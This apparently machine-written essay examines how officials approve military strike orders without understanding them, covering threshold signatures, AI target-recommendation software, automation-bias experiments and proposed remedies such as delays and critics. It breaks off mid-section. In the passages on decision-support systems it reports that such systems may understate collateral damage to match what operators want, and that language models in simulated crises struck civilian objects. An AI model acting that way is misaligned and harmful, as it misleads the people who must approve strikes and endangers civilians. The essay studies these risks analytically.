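# Mandatory Delay, Adversarial Briefing, Statements of Effects and Protected Dissent as Remedies for Uninformed Approval of Military Orders

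## What makes an approval uninformed, and what are the proposed remedies?

Armed forces generally require a second person to approve their gravest orders before anyone carries them out, to catch error and abuse. The approval is uninformed if the approver does not know what the order would do. Such an approver can meet every formal requirement and still miss an error or abuse. The proposed remedies are a mandatory delay before the order takes effect, a briefing by someone assigned to argue against it, a written statement of its foreseeable effects, and protection for people who object.

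Suppose a command wants to send an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself once switched on, into enemy territory. Three of five named officials must sign the order. Each gets a notification on a secure device with an order number, a weapon type, the coordinates of a box on the map, a six-hour window, and a target category given only as "class 7". Three officials sign, and the system verifies their signatures and releases the weapon. None of the three can say what it will hit, because they don't know what class 7 covers, who lives inside the box, or how often the weapon's software mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier.

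### What the signatures prove

Each official has a private key, which is a long secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign an order digitally, the official's device reduces it to a short fingerprint and combines that with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can then check that the signature matches the public key and the order's fingerprint. If an enemy changes one digit of a coordinate, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

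A valid digital signature shows that someone used a particular key to sign an exact string of bytes. If the official kept the key safe, this is strong evidence of where the order came from and that no one altered it. It doesn't show that the official understood the order, because the signature verifies the same way whether the official studied the order for a week, signed it to clear a notification, or saw a different order on screen from the one the device signed.

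Blind signing is approving a message, by hand or by cryptographic key, without being able to tell what it will cause. Cryptocurrency users use the term for approving transactions that their wallets cannot display in readable form. It differs from a "blind signature" in cryptography, where the signer agrees in advance not to see the message. A better display would solve only part of the problem, because even if the officials could read every field of the strike order, the weapon would still choose its targets later, by itself.

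The three-of-five rule is a threshold authorization, in which an order is valid only when at least k of n key-holders have signed it. The rule protects well against theft, because a thief with two keys cannot authorize an order, and it still works when two officials are unavailable. But tolerating missing signatures also weakens refusal. Blocking an order takes n − k + 1 refusals, here three, so two officials who fully understand the order and reject it cannot stop it.

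The three-of-five rule can make a flawed order more likely to pass when officials are poorly informed. Suppose an order has a serious flaw, each official independently misses it with probability q, and anyone who sees it refuses. The order passes when at least three of the five miss the flaw, which happens with probability 10q³(1−q)² + 5q⁴(1−q) + q⁵. If officials miss such flaws 30% of the time, the order passes about 16% of the time, compared with 30% under a single approver. If they miss them 70% of the time, it passes about 84% of the time, compared with 70% under a single approver. The calculation is also generous in assuming that officials miss flaws independently. Officials who read the same summary on the same screen will tend to miss the same thing, and five approvers then provide about as much protection as one.

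### Three conditions for informed approval

Signed consent forms in medicine raise a similar problem. The Belmont Report of 1979, a US commission's statement of principles for research on human subjects, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent: an authorization that a person gives intentionally, with substantial understanding and free of others' control, and a consent that satisfies an institution's rules. A patient who signs a form in a language she cannot read may give only the second kind of consent, as the three officials do.

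Carried over to military orders, the account gives three conditions:

- **Comprehension.** The approver understands what the order does: what force, against which class of target, where, when and within what limits. Doctors sometimes test this by asking the patient to explain the procedure back to them, and nothing prevents a staff officer from asking the same of an official.
- **Foresight.** The approver can foresee the order's main effects, including harm to civilians, and knows the likeliest ways for it to go wrong. An official might know that class 7 means mobile air-defence radars and still not know that one of them is parked beside a clinic.
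- **Freedom to refuse.** The approver can say no, the refusal counts, and it does not cost them their career.

The medical analogy fails in an important way because the people a strike harms are not the people who consent to it. A patient's consent permits a surgeon to do something that would otherwise wrong the patient. An official cannot give such permission on behalf of the people a strike would harm, so informed approval cannot make a strike right in the way that informed consent can make an operation right. But it can mean that someone competent and accountable judges a proposal before it is carried out.

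A patient also has more incentive than an official to inform herself. If she skips the leaflet, she bears the consequences. An official who does not ask what class 7 means bears few of them, and may even find it convenient afterwards not to have known. A patient may reasonably let her doctor decide for her, since the decision concerns her own body, but an official could not defend handing over a decision about someone else's. The official is probably closer to a trustee, who must inform himself because the interests at stake are not his own.

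### When a machine writes the proposal

Decision-support software, which proposes targets, plans or assessments to a human who decides, makes these conditions harder to meet. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes tools that improve the commander's understanding of the battlefield, such as the TITAN ground stations that gather and display data, from tools that suggest courses of action, such as Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses language models for planning. Planning tools discard most of the options before the approver sees any.

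In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for a policy institute, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how an uninformed approval might happen. An AI system merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage for each entry. When the target starts to move, the analyst asks for new options, and the system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the estimate. The officer who approves this option can read everything on the screen and seems well informed, but the proposal and the estimate of its harm come from the same system. The memo warns that such systems may understate collateral damage because their output tends to match what operators want to hear.

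An official who does not know which model drafted the list also lacks a fact that bears on what the order will hit. Drinkall had three general-purpose models choose actions in 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects in some runs, but LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Those models are now old, they were playing a game, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions behave.

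Approvers can trust such a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, ranks it first among the dangers of human-machine teams and thinks that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave it that name in 2015, after experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster who did worse.

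Any remedy has to deal with both, and making approvers more suspicious in general deals with neither. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right, an approver who accepts them all makes 90 correct decisions and lets 10 errors through. If a warier approver rejects 20 at random, they stop 2 errors on average and throw out 18 sound recommendations, which leaves 74 correct decisions. Overreliance, which experimenters measure as agreement with the machine on the cases where it is wrong, has fallen from 100% to 80%, but the approver understands no more than before. The trade may still be worth making if a wrong strike is far worse than a missed one. But a remedy should improve the approver's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

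Kahn raises the harder objection that human control sometimes makes things worse. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely than they can. The example fits tasks where everybody agrees on the goal and only execution is in question, but the approver has to decide whether to strike a particular place at all. Her point still applies to parts of the approval, since a person who redoes a blast calculation by hand may well do it worse than the software.

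### The four remedies

A mandatory delay sets a minimum time between a proposal and its execution, even if the approver wants to act sooner. Time is not one of the three conditions, but comprehension and foresight both require it. The very short approval times that journalists have reported from Gaza and Iran are the obvious argument for a delay, but nobody can make an official spend the time considering the order.

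The critic who supplies counter-arguments may be a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a proposal whether or not they disagree with it, or a red team, a group assigned to challenge a plan from the opponent's or a sceptic's point of view. In the invented case, a critic would have asked what class 7 was. A critic first helps officials understand what they are approving and, if the critic knows the area, also helps them foresee its effects. This remedy works only if the critic has access to something other than the summary the officials already have.

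A statement of effects is a written forecast, prepared before approval, of what an order will cause, including harm to civilians. It helps the approver foresee those effects, and it leaves a record that makes it somewhat harder to claim ignorance later. A forecast by the system that proposed the strike adds little, so it matters a great deal who writes the statement.

Dissent protection supports the freedom to refuse. A dissent channel is a formal route for objecting to a decision with protection against reprisal. It covers staff as well as approvers, because the analyst who knows about the clinic may not hold a key. Under a k-of-n rule, a protected objection does not block the order unless the rules say so. It may only inform the other key-holders, and it has to reach them before they sign.

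The remedies depend on one another. A critic's briefing is of little use if the order has already gone out, and a delay is mostly wasted if the approver has nothing new to read during it.

### What US policy requires

The main US text on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The rule does not specify what level is appropriate. Kahn regards the phrase as deliberately broad enough to cover every kind of system while keeping people responsible for the outcome.

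The directive uses the word "informed" in connection with the interface. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off, so that they can make "informed and appropriate decisions". An operator could know all of this about the machine without knowing who is inside the box. People who authorize the weapon's use must also act with appropriate care and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require a critic or a forecast of each strike's effects, though US targeting doctrine separately provides for collateral-damage estimates.

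It does require multiple approvals for types of autonomous weapon. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before it enters formal development, and three officials must approve it again before fielding. A single refusal at either stage blocks it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attack, where there would be the least time to spare.

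The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover decision-support systems, even those that recommend targets. Their reading seems largely right. An official who authorizes a covered weapon on a machine's advice must still exercise appropriate care, but the testing and interface rules apply to the weapon, not the software that nominated its target. Some lawmakers evidently see the same gap. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

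The directive is also under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The new text must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum holds commanders accountable and requires training, but it does not mention what an approver must understand. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and asked how the update would prevent friendly-fire incidents, including those that begin with a targeting recommendation. The update was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pressed for clearer definitions. The deadline was September 3, but no revised text appears to have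 become public by late October, so the 2023 version is the latest available to the public.

International rules do not currently fill the gap. In September 2026, the United States and Russia secured the removal of a requirement in a draft UN text that a human verify AI-selected targets before a strike, according to *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, a summary of Washington Post reporting by the Ukrainian agency UNN.

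Practice inside the Pentagon may also fall short of its written policy. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the officials surveyed were building the systems themselves.

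## Do approvers really rubber-stamp machine recommendations?

The case for the four remedies rests partly on the belief that officers approve whatever the software proposes. Some Israeli officers who served in the Gaza war have described doing roughly that. But in two experiments with military personnel, published in 2026, participants mostly stuck with their first judgment or trusted a human analyst more than a machine. The interviews and the experiments measure different things, so both may be accurate.

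### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure, 20 seconds per target, comes from journalist Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published on 3 April 2024 by the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call. Lavender is software that scores Palestinians in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. One of the six Israeli intelligence officers Abraham interviewed described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorizing a bombing. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the officer used that time just to make sure the target was male. The officer claimed to have contributed "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping the machine's choices (quoted in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, 2026).

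The figure came from one person describing their own practice. Other testimony also suggests that review was cursory, but does not confirm the number. Abraham also reported that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. According to The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that having a human review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". The Guardian's reporting is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its interviews with the paper, as Fortune (2024) reported. Repetition has since made the figure look firmer than it is. In March 2026 the technology journalist Jacob Ward, quoted in Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), wrote that Israel "approved kills in 20 seconds, 10% error rate accepted",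 without mentioning that the first number came from one officer.

The 10% error rate also comes from Abraham's sources, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that an internal assessment had found about one identification in ten to be wrong. No outsider has audited that rate. If it is right, the list held up to about 3,700 mistakes, and checking a target's sex would have caught few of them. The check could reveal that a man had passed his phone to his wife, but not that he had passed it to his brother. Human Rights Watch, which examined Israeli military publications in 2024, described methods that tie a person to an armed group through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address. Displaced people also change phones and addresses. Human Rights Watch cautioned that it could not fully see which inputs Lavender used.

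The Israeli military replied that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In a June 2024 explanation, it described Lavender as a database for organizing and cross-referencing intelligence and said that being listed in it did not establish that a person was a lawful target. It said of its data tools, "They do not generate orders for strikes." These statements describe what the rules required, whereas the officer described what one person did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison on an international-law blog, finds the two accounts at least partly consistent. In both, a human approves targets after the software has run, so the dispute is over how much analysis happened in between.

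Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) pose a more serious challenge in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, where they judge that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, also published in the NZ Herald, which describes an analyst vetting the software's recommendations and a senior officer adding those that pass to a target bank. But the passage is about the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military sites, so it gives little reason to doubt what an officer said about people on Lavender's list. It is a good reason, though, not to treat 20 seconds as the norm for all Israeli targeting.

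The footnote's other claim matters more for the remedies: Kahn and colleagues think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the important decision came before any officer looked at a name. Two of Abraham's sources alleged that early rules permitted attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians alongside one junior operative. According to Common Dreams' summary, The New York Times found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and up to 500 a day, and that commanders removed the daily limit within days. Such rules work as a standing approval, which covers many later actions within stated limits on target type, area, time and harm. An officer who spent an hour on each name instead of 20 seconds would catch more mistaken identities but would still be applying the same limits.

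Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. By contrast, US officials who analysed the Israeli approach saw no breach of the law of war, though they told Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that Israel was "leaning in towards autonomous processes", according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026).

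### How fast targeting has become

Journalists often infer rubber-stamping from how quickly a force makes decisions. The most quoted comparison comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, who said that target production had gone from 50 a year to 100 a day. He was describing the operation of May 2021, more than two years before the current war began. The system was Habsora, or the Gospel, which directs analysts to objects that may be linked to armed groups. His figures count the targets the system produced, so they don't show how many the military attacked or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

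The American figures concern the Maven Smart System, software that combines computer vision and other data to identify targets. According to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, which Kahn and colleagues cite, the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, used Maven and 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would leave each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else. The staffing comparison is about output and the hourly figure is a goal, so neither measures how well anyone understood the targets.

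The public figures for the 2026 war against Iran are vaguer. Manson reported in March that US Central Command was using Maven to get information to senior commanders within minutes, which had once taken hours or days. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on her article, call such software a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Manson's article is a press account of how fast information reached commanders. They could have used the time saved to think harder about each target or to approve more targets, and the thousands of strikes suggest they did at least some of the latter.

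Testimony about one army also doesn't settle what happens in another. In an essay for Georgia Tech (2026), Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies military technology there, argues that digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them. He credits the American ability to use AI in war to decades of investment and experience. Approvers using the same system could review its recommendations carefully in one headquarters and only glance at them in another.

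High volume is dangerous even when the approvers are good. Yagil Levy and Ori Schwarz illustrate this in a position paper for the Open University of Israel, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة إسرائيلية* ("An Israeli study"). If a new system cuts the rate of mistaken identifications by 90% and the military uses it to attack 300 times as many targets, the number of mistakes rises thirtyfold. Yet each recommendation would deserve more trust than before, so an officer who gave it that trust would not be biased.

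People also infer too much from single strikes. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, said in March 2026 that Israel appeared to be choosing targets in Iran with AI and "without any human oversight". His example was the bombing of a Tehran park called Police Park, which has nothing to do with the police. He may be right about the park, but a tired analyst working from a list of place names could have made the same mistake.

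The public record does not establish that AI played any part in the strike on the school in Minab, in southern Iran. Central Command reportedly used Maven across the campaign, but that does not show how the school got onto a target list. Software may have nominated it, an analyst may have, or it may have come from an older list that nobody had checked. In November, NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) ("AI chose civilians, ambulances and a school in Iran") reported on a study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, in which models selected such places as military targets. The study is a reason to worry about using these models for targeting, but it is not evidence about a strike that took place months earlier. Better evidence would be the record of who or what nominated the building, how old the information about it was, and who reviewed it before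 approval.

### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

Kahn and colleagues tested for automation bias and algorithm aversion among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all of whom were taking its compulsory introductory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total.

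The comparison group came from a study in which Michael Horowitz and Kahn ran the same experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

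Each participant classified aircraft as belonging to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the image obscured. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing. Participants could keep their first answer or change it. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

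| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary statistics) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer (comparison across conditions) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

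Kahn and colleagues report switching rates in two ways, and in both the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The adjusted estimate is the most useful because it in effect measures overreliance. It covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and it accounts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. By this estimate, cadets followed the wrong advice in about one case in twelve, and the public in nearly one in five. These results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

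Differences in practice scores explain part of the gap. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Cadets knew the task better and had more reason to stick to their answers. But the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill doesn't explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, but concede that they cannot prove it. One of their own results counts somewhat against the AI part of that explanation, because participants' measured knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis allowed for whether they were cadets. People who get into West Point may also differ from the other participants in other ways.

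The evidence that cadets are "better calibrated" is also weaker than it sounds. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so cadets gained nothing by trusting the well-tested adviser more. Relying on test records is sensible when an army keeps honest ones, but a commander who relies on a vendor's assurances could be in the same position as the cadets.

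The last number is the most striking, but it probably overstates aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. Yet they analyse 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, about as many as the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted. In that case, "rejecting correct advice" would include people who already had the right answer. They acknowledge a related weakness, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets resist bad advice, but weak evidence that they refuse good advice.

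Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a false alert or to fail to act when no alert comes, and the experiment also tested only the first error. An approver who reviews a machine's list is prone to the second, because nothing on the list prompts them to ask what the machine left out.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online on 2 July 2026, comes closer to the real task. Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system in military use, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project description in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether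 people defer more to AI because it seems objective or rely on human analysts because they doubt AI's abilities and accountability.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, recounts that participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the system did. The gap was largest where the strike would cause high collateral damage, and he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. When they gave participants more detailed information, the gap disappeared. A commenter who summarized the paper under Schneier's (2026) post *AI for Military Support* noted that the second experiment's scenarios came with three points of source data. The second group therefore saw some of the underlying intelligence, which Abraham's sources said officers had no duty to check.

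Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations. One is that the experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, so they could not detect a bias in somebody who approves everything from either source. "No automation bias" here means that participants did not defer more to the machine than to a person, but they may have deferred heavily to both. An officer who rubber-stamped the work of human analysts before Lavender, and then rubber-stamped Lavender's recommendations, would look unbiased on this measure.

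The label "algorithm aversion" also assumes slightly too much, because a lower approval rate does not establish that the machine's advice was better than the participants' own judgment. When a strike might kill many civilians, extra reluctance to act on an unexplained recommendation could be sensible. For the same reason, the finding that more information closed the gap has two possible explanations. The information may have helped participants see which strikes were justified, as the authors think when they credit it with "more thoughtful evaluations", or it may have made the recommendations more persuasive whether or not they were right. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to include recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong and count how often participants refused them.

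### How both kinds of evidence could be right

Time pressure doesn't explain the conflict well. Cadets had 10 seconds or less, at most half the time the Israeli officer described, and still usually resisted wrong advice. They could do so because the question was narrow and the evidence was in front of them: a picture, a guide and three features to compare. The officer had to decide whether a stranger belonged to an armed group, based on an output whose grounds nobody required him to look at. Seconds may be enough to check a wing tip, but extra time doesn't help an approver assess a name and a score without access to the evidence behind them.

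Participants in a survey also have no history with the machine. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked a few hundred entries and found nearly all of them sound has reasonably learned that checking rarely finds an error. A 90% success rate can therefore lead an initially sceptical officer to approve the machine's recommendations without checking them. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, so the experiment measured their first reactions and could not measure habits.

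Approval can also result from orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator's psychology. Abraham's account of sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists closely fits that description. So does the complaint of an Israeli intelligence source, as summarized by Common Dreams, about a "mass assassination factory" that put quantity before quality. Participants in the two experiments had no superior waiting for the next hundred targets and did not have to explain why they refused a recommendation. An officer could privately distrust the machine as much as they did and still approve its recommendations.

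War may also change what people want to approve. According to the same reader under Schneier's post, participants in *Black Box Warfare* who scored higher on vengefulness towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If that summary is accurate, an army could be much less cautious weeks after a massacre of its country's civilians, even if participants in an experiment are cautious on average. Fatigue probably matters too, although the descriptions of the two experiments don't mention varying it.

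The interviews and the experiments may also both mislead. People who talk to journalists about a war are often those it troubled, and six officers are too few to represent an army. Soldiers who know that researchers are studying them may take more care than they would alone on a night shift, as another of Schneier's readers suggested. On balance, the experiments suggest that military personnel don't defer to machines by nature, but the interviews suggest that this protects no one when commanders want a high volume of approvals. Logs of how long officers spent on each recommendation and how often they refused would be better evidence than either. Armed forces could keep such logs, but outsiders rarely see them.

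### What a remedy would have to change

A remedy that only warns approvers against trusting the machine targets a bias that neither experiment found to be dominant, and it can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Lower trust in the software did not make the crew more cautious about firing.

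The harm done by needless distrust depends on the mission. An officer who wrongly refuses to bomb a junior militant at home usually loses a chance that may come again, so much excess suspicion might be justified if it saves the family next door. But a ship's officer who wrongly refuses to believe that a missile is incoming may lose the ship. A rule that favours refusal therefore makes much more sense for planned strikes on people and buildings than for defence against an attack already under way.

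Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias and algorithm aversion may need separate treatments, because the cadets were better than the public on one and no better on the other. The measurement problem with their aversion figure weakens the evidence, but the conclusion is still plausible. They also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti. By their summary, it found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently, and that simplistic or mentally taxing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The finding about explanations is in tension with *Black Box Warfare*, where added detail raised approval of AI-sourced strikes to the level for human-sourced ones. The value of added detail probably depends on whether it gives the approver something to check, such as a dated photograph or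 the original intercept, or merely restates the machine's conclusion at greater length.

Any remedy also needs a test that counts both wrong recommendations approved and sound ones rejected. Airport security software runs a similar test on screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray feed to see whether they notice. A headquarters could mix deliberately wrong recommendations with sound ones and record how many of each an officer approves before and after a delay or a critic is introduced. It would have to do this in exercises or behind a block that stops the order from reaching a weapon. The remedy works if officers approve fewer of the wrong recommendations and about as many of the sound ones, but if they approve fewer of both, they have only become warier.

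Shereshevsky's larger worry, which he presents as theory rather than as a finding, would remain even if nobody ever approved an unlawful strike. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not oblige anyone to attack all of them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or reach them. Software that finds fifty lawful targets a day removes much of that restraint. He and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, suggest tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that involve such software, for instance by presuming a strike illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm. Shereshevsky concedes that nobody yet knows whether an army without the software would destroy much less in a war between bitter enemies.

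Limits of that kind bind the commander who sets the rules, and in Gaza the most consequential approvals may have been made at that level. If a commander decides for thousands of strikes at once how sure the software must be and how many civilians each strike is allowed to kill, a critic and a forecast of effects would help most before that decision.

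## Does more time lead to better judgment?

Extra time seems to improve judgment when people use it to form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. There is much weaker evidence that a pause helps after they have seen it, which is when a mandatory delay on a military order usually comes. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid volunteers doing tasks in which mistakes harmed no one.

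### Fast and slow thinking

The case for delay rests on dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). People make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and keep slow, analytic reasoning for the few that seem to need it. Quick thinking usually works, and expert skill consists partly of fast pattern recognition. But quick thinking also produces predictable errors, and people would rather avoid the effort of analytic reasoning.

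Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply the theory to AI advice. They argue that people rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits and instead follow a general rule such as "this system is usually right". That would explain why adding explanations to recommendations has done little to reduce overreliance. A person who doesn't read an explanation closely may still take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

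Medicine has a similar problem, since many diagnostic errors come from doctors who have the necessary knowledge but reason badly with it. Medical educators have tried teaching doctors about common biases, and hospitals have tried interrupting doctors at the moment of decision with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a demand to rule out an alternative. These interruptions are called cognitive forcing functions. In an interface, the term means a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. The medical studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that interruptions improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

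If the theory is right, more time helps only by giving people a chance to think. A delay could fail because people don't use it to think, and a well-placed question could improve judgment with hardly any delay.

### Three ways to make people think first

Buçinca and colleagues brought forcing functions into research on AI advice with a 15-minute online experiment on 199 adults in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour, choosing from lists of about ten.

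The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something harmless. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. Others used one of three forcing designs:

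- They waited 30 seconds, while the screen displayed "AI is processing the image", before the suggestion appeared.
- They decided first without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They saw no suggestion unless they clicked a button to ask for it.

A further group had no AI at all.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
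| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient (overreliance) | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of participants who found the right ingredient. But participants who never saw the AI's advice found the right ingredient almost twice as often as those in the forcing designs.

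Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so if forcing raised success on that quarter by 19 percentage points and overall accuracy barely changed, it must have lowered success on the rest. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants probably found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the value of forcing depends on how often the AI is wrong. With one error in four, the gains and losses nearly cancel. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong once in ten, forcing would catch about two more errors in every 100 recommendations and lose four or five correct answers. An armed force should still accept that trade if it thinks a wrong strike is at least two and a half times as bad as a missed one. In practice the rates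 would shift, because people trust an accurate AI more.

When the advice was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This matters for adoption because units that find a forcing step irritating will press to have it removed.

The benefit was also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among the half of the sample that scored higher, forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57%. The fall in the other half, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. The higher scorers had followed the wrong advice more often. The lower scorers made more mistakes of their own, which left them fewer chances to repeat the AI's. A delay may therefore do least for an approver who dislikes the work of checking.

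### Is waiting enough?

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but this does not establish that a 30-second wait is as good as deciding first. Each participant used only two of nine interfaces, three of which the paper does not report, so probably about 50 people tried the wait. An experiment of that size would detect only large differences. The wait also came before the suggestion, when participants had a photograph to look at but no suggestion to accept yet.

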